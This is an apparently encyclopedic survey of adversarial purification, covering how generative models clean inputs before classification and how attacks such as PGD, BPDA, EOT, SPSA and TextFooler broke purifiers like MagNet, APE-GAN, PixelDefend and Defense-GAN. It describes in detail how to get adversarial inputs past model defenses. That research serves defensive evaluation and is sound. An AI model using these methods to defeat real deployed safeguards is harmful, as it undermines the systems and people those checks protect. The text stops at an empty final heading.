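# Adversarial purification: cleaning inputs with generative and language models before classification

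## Adversarial examples and the idea of cleaning the input

Adversarial purification is a defense against deliberately altered inputs to machine-learning models. A second model, the purifier, rewrites every input before it reaches the protected model, usually an image or text classifier. The purifier is typically a generative model, which has learned what ordinary data look like. The rewriting is meant to remove the alteration and keep everything else. Since 2017, researchers have tried this with most kinds of generative model, first on small images and later on text, chatbot prompts and screenshots.

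An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gives a wrong output. For the best-known one, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) took a photograph of a panda and moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They moved each pixel in the direction that increases the classifier's error, which they found from the gradient of its loss. A person cannot tell the altered copy from the original, but the classifier, GoogLeNet, labeled the copy a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes.

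Small changes to each pixel can have a large combined effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose one unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average absolute value m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n. This increase can be large even when ε is small, because n can exceed a hundred thousand. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the sum because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

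Text has no pixels to adjust, so attackers replace words. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an attack that deletes each word in turn to find the ones that most affect the classifier's score. It then tries synonyms for those words, keeping only those that have the same part of speech and leave the sentence's meaning close to the original by an automatic measure. One movie review read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" reversed the classifier's prediction. On a set of movie reviews, the accuracy of the language model BERT fell from 86.0% to 11.5% when TextFooler changed about one word in six. When the same share of words was changed at random positions, accuracy fell to 68.3%.

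Both cases fit the definition in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025), in which the model's label changes, a human annotator's label does not, and the two inputs lie within some small distance of each other. For text, the human label usually, but not always, stays the same. When Jin and colleagues had people label original and altered reviews, the labels agreed in 92% of cases.

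### The attacker's problem

Let f be the classifier and g the purifier. The defended system is then f(g(x)), the notation of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, with g(x) ≈ x. An attacker who holds an input x with true label y wants to solve

maximize L(f(g(x + d)), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, d is the perturbation, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. An attack on the classifier alone omits g from the formula. Many results in the history of purification depended on whether the experimenters included g.

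The bars around d stand for a norm, a measure of size. Under the ℓ∞ norm (l-infinity), the size of d is its largest entry in absolute value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the straight-line length of d, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 color images in ten classes, are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models at the ℓ∞ budget and 20 at the ℓ2 budget on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 is common.

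Neither CIFAR-10 budget contains the other. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3/255 to each of an image's 3,072 values if they all change equally, well inside the ℓ∞ limit, but it also allows a single value to move halfway across its range, far outside that limit. Text has no natural norm, so Jin and colleagues use a minimum similarity score instead.

For a large network nobody can solve the maximization exactly, so attackers climb toward a solution. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

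x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(f(g(x′)), y)) )

The attacker starts at x, or at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the current input x′, and moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings the result back inside the budget, which for ℓ∞ means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The panda attack is one such step with α = ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times around the same image and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

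That conjecture depends on a useful gradient, and a purifier that is random or non-differentiable can easily spoil it. Attackers have two standard remedies. BPDA replaces the purifier with a simple stand-in when computing gradients, and EOT averages gradients over many random runs.

### What the scores measure

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked inputs, and any drop in it caused by the purifier is the clean accuracy loss. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget.

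Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on the true value, which is the share of inputs for which no perturbation in the budget causes an error. Any error the attack finds is real, but it tries only some perturbations and can miss others that work. The score counts those misses as robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) give an example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. PGD made no progress on one CIFAR-10 model because the classifier was so confident that the gradient rounded to zero at almost every pixel. When they divided the classifier's raw outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, much of the apparent robustness disappeared.

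Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times. Croce and Hein ran the bundle on more than 50 models from 35 papers and measured lower robust accuracy than published in all but two cases. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 models. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test, and that caution matters a great deal for purifiers because they didn't design the bundle around the ways a particular g can make its attacks fail.

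### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the weights of both f and g. Under Athalye and colleagues' definition, the attacker doesn't know the random numbers that a randomized defense will use. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) also considers an attacker who knows these numbers. A grey-box attacker knows the target model but not the purifier's details, and in practice often attacks f alone. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the attack on a substitute system and reuses the result. An attack is adaptive if its designer knows of the defense and targets the purifier and classifier together. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes adaptive white-box attacks as the strongest empirical test.

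One early purifier shows how much this matters. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a denoising network to protect Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The version in the table below learned to make the classifier's outputs on a cleaned image match its outputs on the original. A related version won first place among 107 teams in a 2017 defense competition. A few months later, Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used the released code to run ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together.

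| Attack on ImageNet images, budget 4/255 | Classifier alone | With the denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 76.7% | 76.2% |
| Grey-box: aimed at the classifier, ignoring the denoiser | 14.5% | 75.2% |
| Transfer: built on Inception v4 | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| White-box: PGD through denoiser and classifier (Athalye and Carlini) | not reported | 0% |

The attack used only existing techniques. Liao and colleagues had called their grey-box test "white-box", though they conceded in a footnote that others would call it oblivious. They also argued that true white-box attacks are unlikely against practical systems. Athalye and Carlini replied that any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place.

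The reply looks right, and later work strengthens it. Keeping the purifier secret helps only if the attacker cannot find a good substitute, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks built on one suitable purifier transfer to others in the same family. The gap between threat models also persists. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defenses on web-shop pages of the kind an AI agent reads, and plain JPEG compression scored 40.0% against a grey-box attacker (uncertainty interval 28.3 to 51.7) and 8.3% against an adaptive one (1.7 to 16.7). The test used only 60 pages, but the intervals do not overlap.

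Comparing results across threat models also helps check whether the white-box attack is working properly. A white-box attacker can do everything a less informed one can, so a defense should score lowest against white-box attacks. If a transfer attack does more damage, Athalye and colleagues take it as a sign that the defense masks its gradients and that the white-box attack needs fixing.

### Adversarial training and the case for purification

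The main rival to purification changes the classifier instead of the input. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for classifier weights θ that

minimize the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

In each round, the trainer approximates the inner maximization as an attacker would, by running PGD against the current classifier. The outer minimization is then ordinary training on the altered images with their correct labels. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy under white-box PGD and 64% under transfer attacks. These results are modest, but they held up the next year, when Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defense and measured 47%.

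Adversarial training multiplies the computation needed, because it runs an attack inside every training step. It also lowers accuracy on clean images. Athalye and colleagues trained an ordinary wide ResNet, a common image classifier, to 95% on CIFAR-10. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists wide ResNets that were adversarially trained without extra data. Their clean accuracy is between 85% and 89% when trained for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and between 88% and 92% when trained for the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The protection is also mostly limited to the type of attack used in training. In another comparison in the same paper, a classifier trained against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 49.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, 19.2% under an ℓ2 attack and 4.8% under StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of recoloring them. A classifier trained against StAdv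 kept 53.9% accuracy under StAdv and 0.1% under the ℓ∞ attack.

Nie and colleagues cite these weaknesses in arguing for purification, which doesn't require retraining the classifier. The generative model is trained only on clean data, so it requires no assumptions about the attack, and one purifier can serve many classifiers. Their purifier, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model (a generator that works by removing noise) and scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% on the same three attacks. However, later attacks lowered the robustness reported for diffusion purifiers.

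The claim about serving many classifiers has some direct support. Liao and colleagues put a denoiser trained for Inception v3 in front of a ResNet. Under the grey-box attack at 4/255, it scored 75.8%, against 76.1% for a denoiser trained for that ResNet. This is evidence that purifiers can be moved between classifiers, but it doesn't show that they withstand a white-box attacker. The denoiser also lacked the second advantage, because it was trained on 210,000 adversarial images.

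Unlike adversarial training, purification requires extra computation for every input the system classifies, because the purifier must process it first. Nie and colleagues say that their purifier is too slow for real-time tasks.

### Why cleaning might work, and how it fails

Purification is based on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the distribution of natural data and that a model of that distribution can move them back. The first part of this hypothesis goes back at least to Goodfellow and colleagues, who remarked that classifiers do well on naturally occurring data but fail at points that have low probability under the data distribution. A classifier has had no training at such points, so its behavior there is more or less arbitrary.

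Hoang and colleagues divide purifiers into two kinds by how they return an input to the natural data. The first kind treats natural images as a thin surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible pixel arrays, and projects the input onto the nearest part of that surface. The second kind moves the input toward higher probability density until it reaches a region where natural data are common. Hoang and colleagues also offer some evidence for the hypothesis that adversarial images lie away from the natural data. When they add noise to an image and let a generative model reconstruct it, the reconstruction error is typically larger for adversarial images than for nearby natural ones.

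That evidence concerns where adversarial examples lie, but a defense also needs g to return each one to the correct class. An adaptive attacker chooses d based on the output of f(g(x + d)), and can search for inputs that g itself moves into the wrong class. The purified image may then look perfectly natural but show the wrong thing. Moving inputs back to the distribution also doesn't help when the classifier misclassifies natural images, as every classifier sometimes does.

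A purifier can therefore fail by leaving the perturbation in or by changing what the input means. Liao and colleagues first tried two simpler denoisers, which show one failure each. One was a U-net, a network with shortcuts that preserve fine detail, trained to match clean images pixel by pixel. It lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 76.7% to 75.3%, and brought attacked images closer to the originals. But accuracy under the grey-box attack at 4/255 rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. The small remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until, near the output, it was almost as large as it would have been without cleaning.

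The other denoiser was an autoencoder, which compresses the image through a narrow bottleneck and rebuilds it. With it, the classifier scored 51.4% under the same attack, but accuracy on clean images fell to 58.3% because the bottleneck discarded detail the classifier needed.

Replacing a single word can change the meaning of a text. Jin and colleagues give an example from a task in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. They list replacing "kid" with "girl" as a way for an attack to go wrong, and a purifier that replaces words to undo an attack can make the same substitution.

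## 2017 to 2018: autoencoders, GANs and PixelCNN, and how they were broken

Four purifiers built on generative models appeared within about a year, and attackers broke all of them. MagNet and APE-GAN clean an image with one pass through a trained network. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN search for a natural-looking image close to the input. The search made ordinary gradient attacks fail, and only new attack methods showed that it gave little protection.

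### MagNet and APE-GAN

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders trained only on clean images. Such a network should reconstruct natural images closely and other inputs less well. A detector measures the reconstruction error ‖x − ae(x)‖, where ae is the autoencoder, and rejects the image x if the error is above a threshold. If the image passes, a reformer replaces x with ae(x) before classification. The detector is meant to catch large perturbations and the reformer to remove small ones.

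On MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector would reject at most 0.1% of clean images. CIFAR-10 is harder, so they added detectors for it that compare the classifier's output probabilities on x and ae(x). These probabilities can differ a lot even when the two images look alike.

Meng and Chen first tested MagNet against an attacker who knew the classifier but was unaware of MagNet, a setting they called black-box. Against Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, MagNet raised accuracy from 0% to 99.5% on MNIST and from 0% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10, counting rejected adversarial images as correct. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

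On CIFAR-10, an iterative ℓ∞ attack got past MagNet on 4.0% of images with a budget of 0.010, but on only 0.1% with a budget of 0.025. This drop should have raised suspicion. An attacker with the larger budget can still make the smaller change, so a competent attack cannot get worse as the budget grows. This one did because it did not account for the detector, which catches large changes more easily.

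Meng and Chen conceded that a white-box attacker defeats MagNet. When they ran the attack through their own reformer, every image it produced fooled the system. To make the defence less predictable, they trained eight autoencoders together, with a penalty for resembling each other, and had the system pick one at random as the reformer. They then tested a "grey-box" attacker, who knew the design but not which autoencoder would be used. An attack built on one autoencoder left accuracy at about 0% when the system picked the same one and above 90% when it picked another. With a random pick, accuracy was about 81%, roughly what a one-in-eight chance of a correct guess would give. The test covered only attacks aimed at one autoencoder at a time.

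Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, aimed at many. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, without seeing the defender's, and looked for an image x′ that would

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + a · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + b · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Here Rⱼ is the j-th reformer, and ℓ is low when the classifier gives the reformed image the label the attacker wants. Dⱼ is a detector's score and τⱼ its threshold, so the last sum is zero when all the detectors accept the image. Carlini and Wagner found the weights a and b by binary search. They also made their own detectors stricter than the real ones, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, to leave a margin for error when they moved the attack to the defender's system.

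The attack made the classifier output a wrong label that Carlini and Wagner had chosen at random beforehand on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. Compared with an attack on the undefended classifier, the mean ℓ2 distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, which is still below the budget of 0.5 now usual for CIFAR-10. An image that fools 32 autoencoders at once probably exploits something they have in common, in which case training more of them doesn't help much.

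An attacker who knows nothing about MagNet can still often get past it. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the classifier without MagNet, using a method that also penalizes the ℓ1 distortion, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. At each step it cancels any change below a cutoff, so the perturbation ends up on the pixels that matter most. About 90% of the resulting images got past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for Carlini and Wagner's original ℓ2 attack.

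The MNIST result is more convincing than the CIFAR-10 one. Lu and colleagues trained their own MagNet and couldn't reproduce the best published results. Their CIFAR-10 copy seems to have been weak to begin with, since the same attack reached 52% against it but stayed below 20% in Meng and Chen's tests. The ℓ1 images also had more ℓ2 distortion, 2.80 against 1.48 on MNIST.

APE-GAN replaces the autoencoder with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The generator normally starts from random numbers. In the version that Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, built, it starts from an attacked image and learns to output the clean original. Its training loss combines two terms:

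0.7 × (mean squared pixel error) + 0.3 × (loss for failing to fool the discriminator)

Unlike MagNet, APE-GAN needs adversarial images for training. Shen and colleagues made them with the single-step attack used in the panda example, but the purifier also worked against attacks not used in training. Under Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, it raised accuracy from 0% to 98.5% on MNIST, from 0% to 69.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 0.3% to 73.9% on ImageNet. It lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.1 percentage points. Shen and colleagues described these attacks as white-box, but the attacker had access only to the classifier, not to the purifier.

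Carlini and Wagner broke APE-GAN with their existing attack. They changed only the loss, computing it on the classifier's output for G(x′) instead of x′, where G is the generator. Because G is differentiable, the gradient passes through it. The attack succeeded on every image tested, and mean distortion rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

They then measured how far the images were from the originals before and after purification. The mean distance was 4.3 for the attacked images and 5.8 for APE-GAN's cleaned versions. The attack had found faint lines that the generator made stronger, so the purifier was adding to the perturbation instead of removing it. Including the purifier had given the attacker one more network to exploit.

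### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, were the ones who called this kind of cleaning purification. They used a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts an image one pixel value at a time and so can assign a probability to the whole image:

p(X) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

They trained it on clean images and found that it typically gave adversarial images probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones, although it had no information about the attacks or the classifier. This is good evidence that adversarial examples lie away from natural data, but weaker evidence that they fool classifiers for that reason. Random noise of up to 8/255 also made images improbable, yet an undefended classifier still labeled 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 0% under an iterative attack of the same size.

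PixelDefend looks for the most probable image near the input:

maximize p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

Nobody can solve this exactly for a real image, and when Song and colleagues tried a standard gradient-based optimizer, it usually ended at a less probable image. They used a greedy procedure instead. It goes through the image row by row and replaces each pixel value with the most probable level within ε_defend of the original, according to the PixelCNN and given the values already cleaned. For CIFAR-10 they set ε_defend to 16 levels out of 255. A much larger setting would turn every input into the same, most probable image.

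The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that PixelDefend, which uses one model as both detector and reformer, is close to MagNet. Its reported robustness was lower than MagNet's, but Song and colleagues took the worst result over several attacks. At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, PixelDefend raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 46%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 85%. Their headline figure of 70% came from adding adversarial training and a rule that adjusts ε_defend to the input, which they tuned with knowledge of the possible attacks.

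The attacks behind these figures targeted the classifier alone. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system by writing out the pixel-by-pixel procedure as one very deep network and computing gradients through it. The gradients vanished, and after about ten hours the attack had produced 100 "adversarial" images identical to the originals. They took this as evidence that such examples are hard to find, but an attack that returns its input unchanged doesn't test the defense. They also argued that because the two models are trained separately, a change that makes an image more probable seldom also makes the classifier wrong.

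Defense-GAN searches in a different space. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on clean images, so that its generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into a realistic image. To classify an input x, the system does the following:

1. Pick R random starting points for z.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖².
3. Keep the best result, z*, and classify G(z*) instead of x.

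The classifier therefore receives only images that the generator can make. On MNIST, with 100 steps, increasing the number of restarts from 1 to 20 raised clean accuracy from 70% to almost 100%, and accuracy under a transfer attack from 53% to 95%. More steps help only up to a point, because a long search begins to reproduce the perturbation along with the image. With ten restarts, accuracy under the same attack was 80% at 25 steps, 93% at 400 and 91% at 1,600.

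Samangouei and colleagues claimed that Defense-GAN was robust to white-box attacks, a claim MagNet's designers had not made for their own defense. On MNIST, Defense-GAN kept between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy across four classifiers and three attacks, even when the attacker knew the random starting points. MagNet scored at most 19.1% in the same tests. Samangouei and colleagues attributed the difference to Defense-GAN's search, because an attacker would have to backpropagate through all 200 steps.

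### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues argued that results like these reflect failed attacks. They examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference and concluded that seven, including PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. Such a defense leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, but adversarial examples still exist. The paper describes three ways this happens and how an attacker can overcome each.

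Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. The remedy is BPDA. Since a purifier satisfies g(x) ≈ x, its derivative should be roughly that of the identity function, which is 1. The attacker can then use

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

The attacker runs the real purifier, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. If the identity function is too crude an approximation of the purifier g, the attacker can replace it with any differentiable function that resembles g.

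For example, suppose a classifier takes two pixels, computes the score 2u₁ − 3u₂ + 0.65, and answers "cat" when the score is positive. The purifier rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. The input is (0.48, 0.52), the true label is "cat", and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.04.

Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the true gradient of the whole system is zero and PGD never changes the input. BPDA treats the rounding as the identity, which gives the gradient (2, −3). To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first pixel and increases the second in steps of 0.02.

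| Step | Input | Score without rounding | Input after rounding | Score of the defended system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.05 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.54) | −0.05 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 |
| 2 | (0.44, 0.56) | −0.15 | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.35 |

An attacker who ignored the rounding would stop after step 1, believing that the attack had worked. With BPDA, the attacker sees that the real score is still 0.15 and takes a second step, which pushes both pixels across a rounding boundary and changes the label. The rounding helps the attacker here, because it turns a change of 0.04 in each pixel into a change of 0.1. If the input had been (0.50, 0.50), no change within the budget would have crossed a boundary, so the rounding would have protected it.

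The attacker needs the real purifier on the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack was completely ineffective against PixelDefend when it used the stand-in on both passes.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense. A gradient from a single draw may point in a direction that doesn't help on the next one. EOT works with the average over draws instead. If the defense applies a random transformation t, then

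∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

where E is the average over t. The attacker estimates the right-hand side by averaging the gradients from several draws. Against one of the nine defenses, a network that switches off neurons at random, ten draws per step gave useful gradients.

Vanishing and exploding gradients appear when a defense runs a long loop, as both PixelDefend and Defense-GAN do. Reparameterization avoids this problem. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the purifier g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The system's output is then f(h(z)), and the attacker can adjust z without differentiating g.

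Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that an evaluation suffers from masked gradients. One is a transfer attack that does more damage than a white-box attack. The other four are:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack with no limit on distortion succeeds on fewer than 100% of images, although it could replace the image entirely.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
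- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Defense-GAN's own evaluation showed the second sign. Samangouei and colleagues used an ℓ2 attack with no distortion limit, but Athalye and colleagues report that it fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%.

### New attacks on PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, with the identity as the stand-in, to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 46% to 9%, at about the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used a newer version of the PixelCNN because a trained copy was available. They also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found that it added no robustness.

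A second group reached almost the same figure without using gradients. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used SPSA, a method that needs only the system's outputs. It picks a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, computes the loss L at x + δv and at x − δv for some small δ, and estimates the gradient as

v · [L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)] / 2δ

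averaged over many choices of v. Their attack brought PixelDefend from 75%, in their own rerun of the original evaluation, to below 10%. It also took the denoiser of Liao and colleagues to 0% on ImageNet, as Athalye and Carlini's attack had. Two unrelated methods agreeing on PixelDefend makes it very unlikely that the low score is a quirk of BPDA.

Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true error under attack and the error that this particular attack finds. For PixelDefend, the gap was more than 65 points. They suggest that anyone evaluating a defense should ask whether the attack would find adversarial examples if any existed, which the ten-hour attack by Song and colleagues would not have done.

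Defense-GAN resisted attack longer. Athalye and colleagues first attacked an idealized version that always finds the point in the generator's range closest to the input. They used reparameterization, with the generator as h, and searched over z for an image G(z) that was close to the original digit but that the classifier got wrong. They found one every time, and on average these images needed only 1.46 times the distortion that fools the unprotected classifier. A perfect projector would pass each of them to the classifier unchanged, because each is already in the generator's range. This contradicts the defense's assumption that images in that range are not adversarial.

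The same images failed against the real Defense-GAN. Its search starts from random points and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it ends at an image near the attacker's G(z) but not exactly on it, and the classifier often labels that image correctly. This inaccuracy acted much like random noise and helped the defense. A better projector would have returned the adversarial image more faithfully and scored worse.

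Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55%, well below the claimed figures. BPDA's identity function is probably a poor approximation of Defense-GAN's search because the search discards most changes to the input. BPDA later proved weak against diffusion purifiers too. In a 2018 conference talk, Carlini named completely breaking Defense-GAN as an open challenge.

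A 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) met it by combining reparameterization with EOT. The attack looks for a z that will

maximize E[L(f(G(z) + noise), y)] subject to G(z) staying within the budget around x

The noise has a fixed length and a random direction, and it represents the projector's error. Averaging over it favors images whose whole neighborhood the classifier gets wrong, so where the search stops matters much less. Accuracy fell to 3% with the settings that Athalye and colleagues had used and to 5% with those of the original Defense-GAN paper. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) credits this attack with breaking the defense.

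The attack was allowed an ℓ2 distortion of about 4.0. This was generous, since an average of 1.45 was enough to fool the unprotected classifier, so Defense-GAN may still have made smaller attacks harder. But the limit was well within what Samangouei and colleagues had claimed Defense-GAN could withstand. Two of their three attacks could change every pixel by 0.3, an ℓ2 distortion of up to 8.4 on an MNIST image.

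Jalal and colleagues then worked on the classifier rather than the purifier. They used the generator to find pairs of similar images that the classifier labeled differently, and trained the classifier on these pairs alongside ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, this raised robust accuracy under PGD from 91.88%, for the best earlier method, to 96.26%.

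## 2019 to 2022: energy-based and score-based purifiers

In 2019, researchers began building purifiers from energy-based models, which clean an image in many small steps, usually with random noise. By 2021, they had reported higher robust accuracy for two of these purifiers than for standard adversarial training, and neither required changing the classifier. Both evaluations used attacks that only approximated the purifier's gradient. In 2022, another group attacked one of the two using a directly computed gradient, and its robust accuracy fell by half.

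### Energy-based models and Langevin sampling

An energy-based model is a network U that gives every image x a single number, its energy. A low energy means a high probability:

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over every possible image, but a purifier needs only the gradient of U to find small changes that would make an image more probable.

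Langevin sampling uses this gradient to draw random images from the model. Each step moves the image slightly down the energy gradient and adds fresh noise:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) · ∇U(xₖ) + τ · zₖ

Here τ sets the step size and zₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. To purify an image, the defender uses it as the starting point for sampling.

After enough sampling steps, the result depends only on the model and not on the starting image. This removes the perturbation but also loses the original class, so an image of a cat may become an image of a truck. In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) argue that a run of intermediate length can remove the perturbation and keep the class. The sampler moves fairly quickly among similar images but seldom crosses to a very different kind of image, a behavior known as metastability. The image can therefore lose its fine detail, including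 the perturbation, while still showing a cat. This works only if the regions where the sampler lingers match the classifier's classes. Hill and colleagues observed such a match in their experiments but did not prove that it must occur.

*Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019) claimed robustness for its model. So did *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019), which reinterpreted an ordinary classifier as an energy-based model. Hill and colleagues later tested both models on CIFAR-10 with a grey-box PGD attack at 8/255. Ten Langevin steps, the number used in the original defenses, raised accuracy from 32.2% to 36.7% for the first model and from 9.3% to 12.6% for the second. Even 1,500 steps raised accuracy only to 37.5% and 23.8%.

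### Longer runs

Hill and colleagues attributed the failure of long Langevin runs to the way energy-based models are trained. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the network's own Langevin samples. The samples usually look realistic after about 100 steps, but after thousands of steps they become oversaturated images that a classifier cannot label. Hill and colleagues fixed this by training with Adam for 50,000 batches, then switching to plain stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate for another 100,000. In the second phase, samples from long runs gradually came to resemble those from short runs.

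Robustness depended heavily on the number of steps. Hill and colleagues set τ to 0.01, so the noise alone would shift a typical pixel by about 0.03 after ten steps, roughly the size of an 8/255 perturbation. After 100 steps the shift would be about 0.1, but the defense still had almost no robustness, so in this case covering the perturbation with noise was not enough. Robustness stopped improving at around 2,000 steps, and they chose 1,500.

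Because the sampling is random, two draws from the same image can receive different labels. Hill and colleagues averaged the classifier's raw outputs over many draws, using 150 in their final system. With about ten draws, many images had unstable labels, although the same images were consistently classified correctly with about 150. An evaluation that uses few draws can therefore count an error caused by random sampling as a successful attack.

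The attack on this defense combined BPDA, with the identity function standing in for the purifier on the backward pass, and EOT over 15 random draws. It ran for 50 steps from each of five random starting points, and every apparent success was checked with 150 draws. One pass over the CIFAR-10 test set took about two and a half days on four graphics cards.

Under this attack, the system's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.9% at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 84.1%, down from 95.3% for the classifier alone. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, its robust accuracy was 67.6% and its clean accuracy was 92.2%. Hill and colleagues wrote that they had solved the long-standing problem of securing an ordinary classifier after training.

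Hill and colleagues measured how quickly nearby images drift apart during sampling and found that the process was slightly chaotic, meaning that small differences grow. They considered this a protection against BPDA, because a small change in the attack changes the purified image unpredictably. But as with PixelDefend, adversarial examples can exist even when there is no useful gradient for finding them. Hill and colleagues also showed that more steps or more draws would have improved their attack only a little. This means they had pushed BPDA close to its limit, but it isn't evidence that BPDA was the best attack available.

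### ADP: ten steps instead of 1,500

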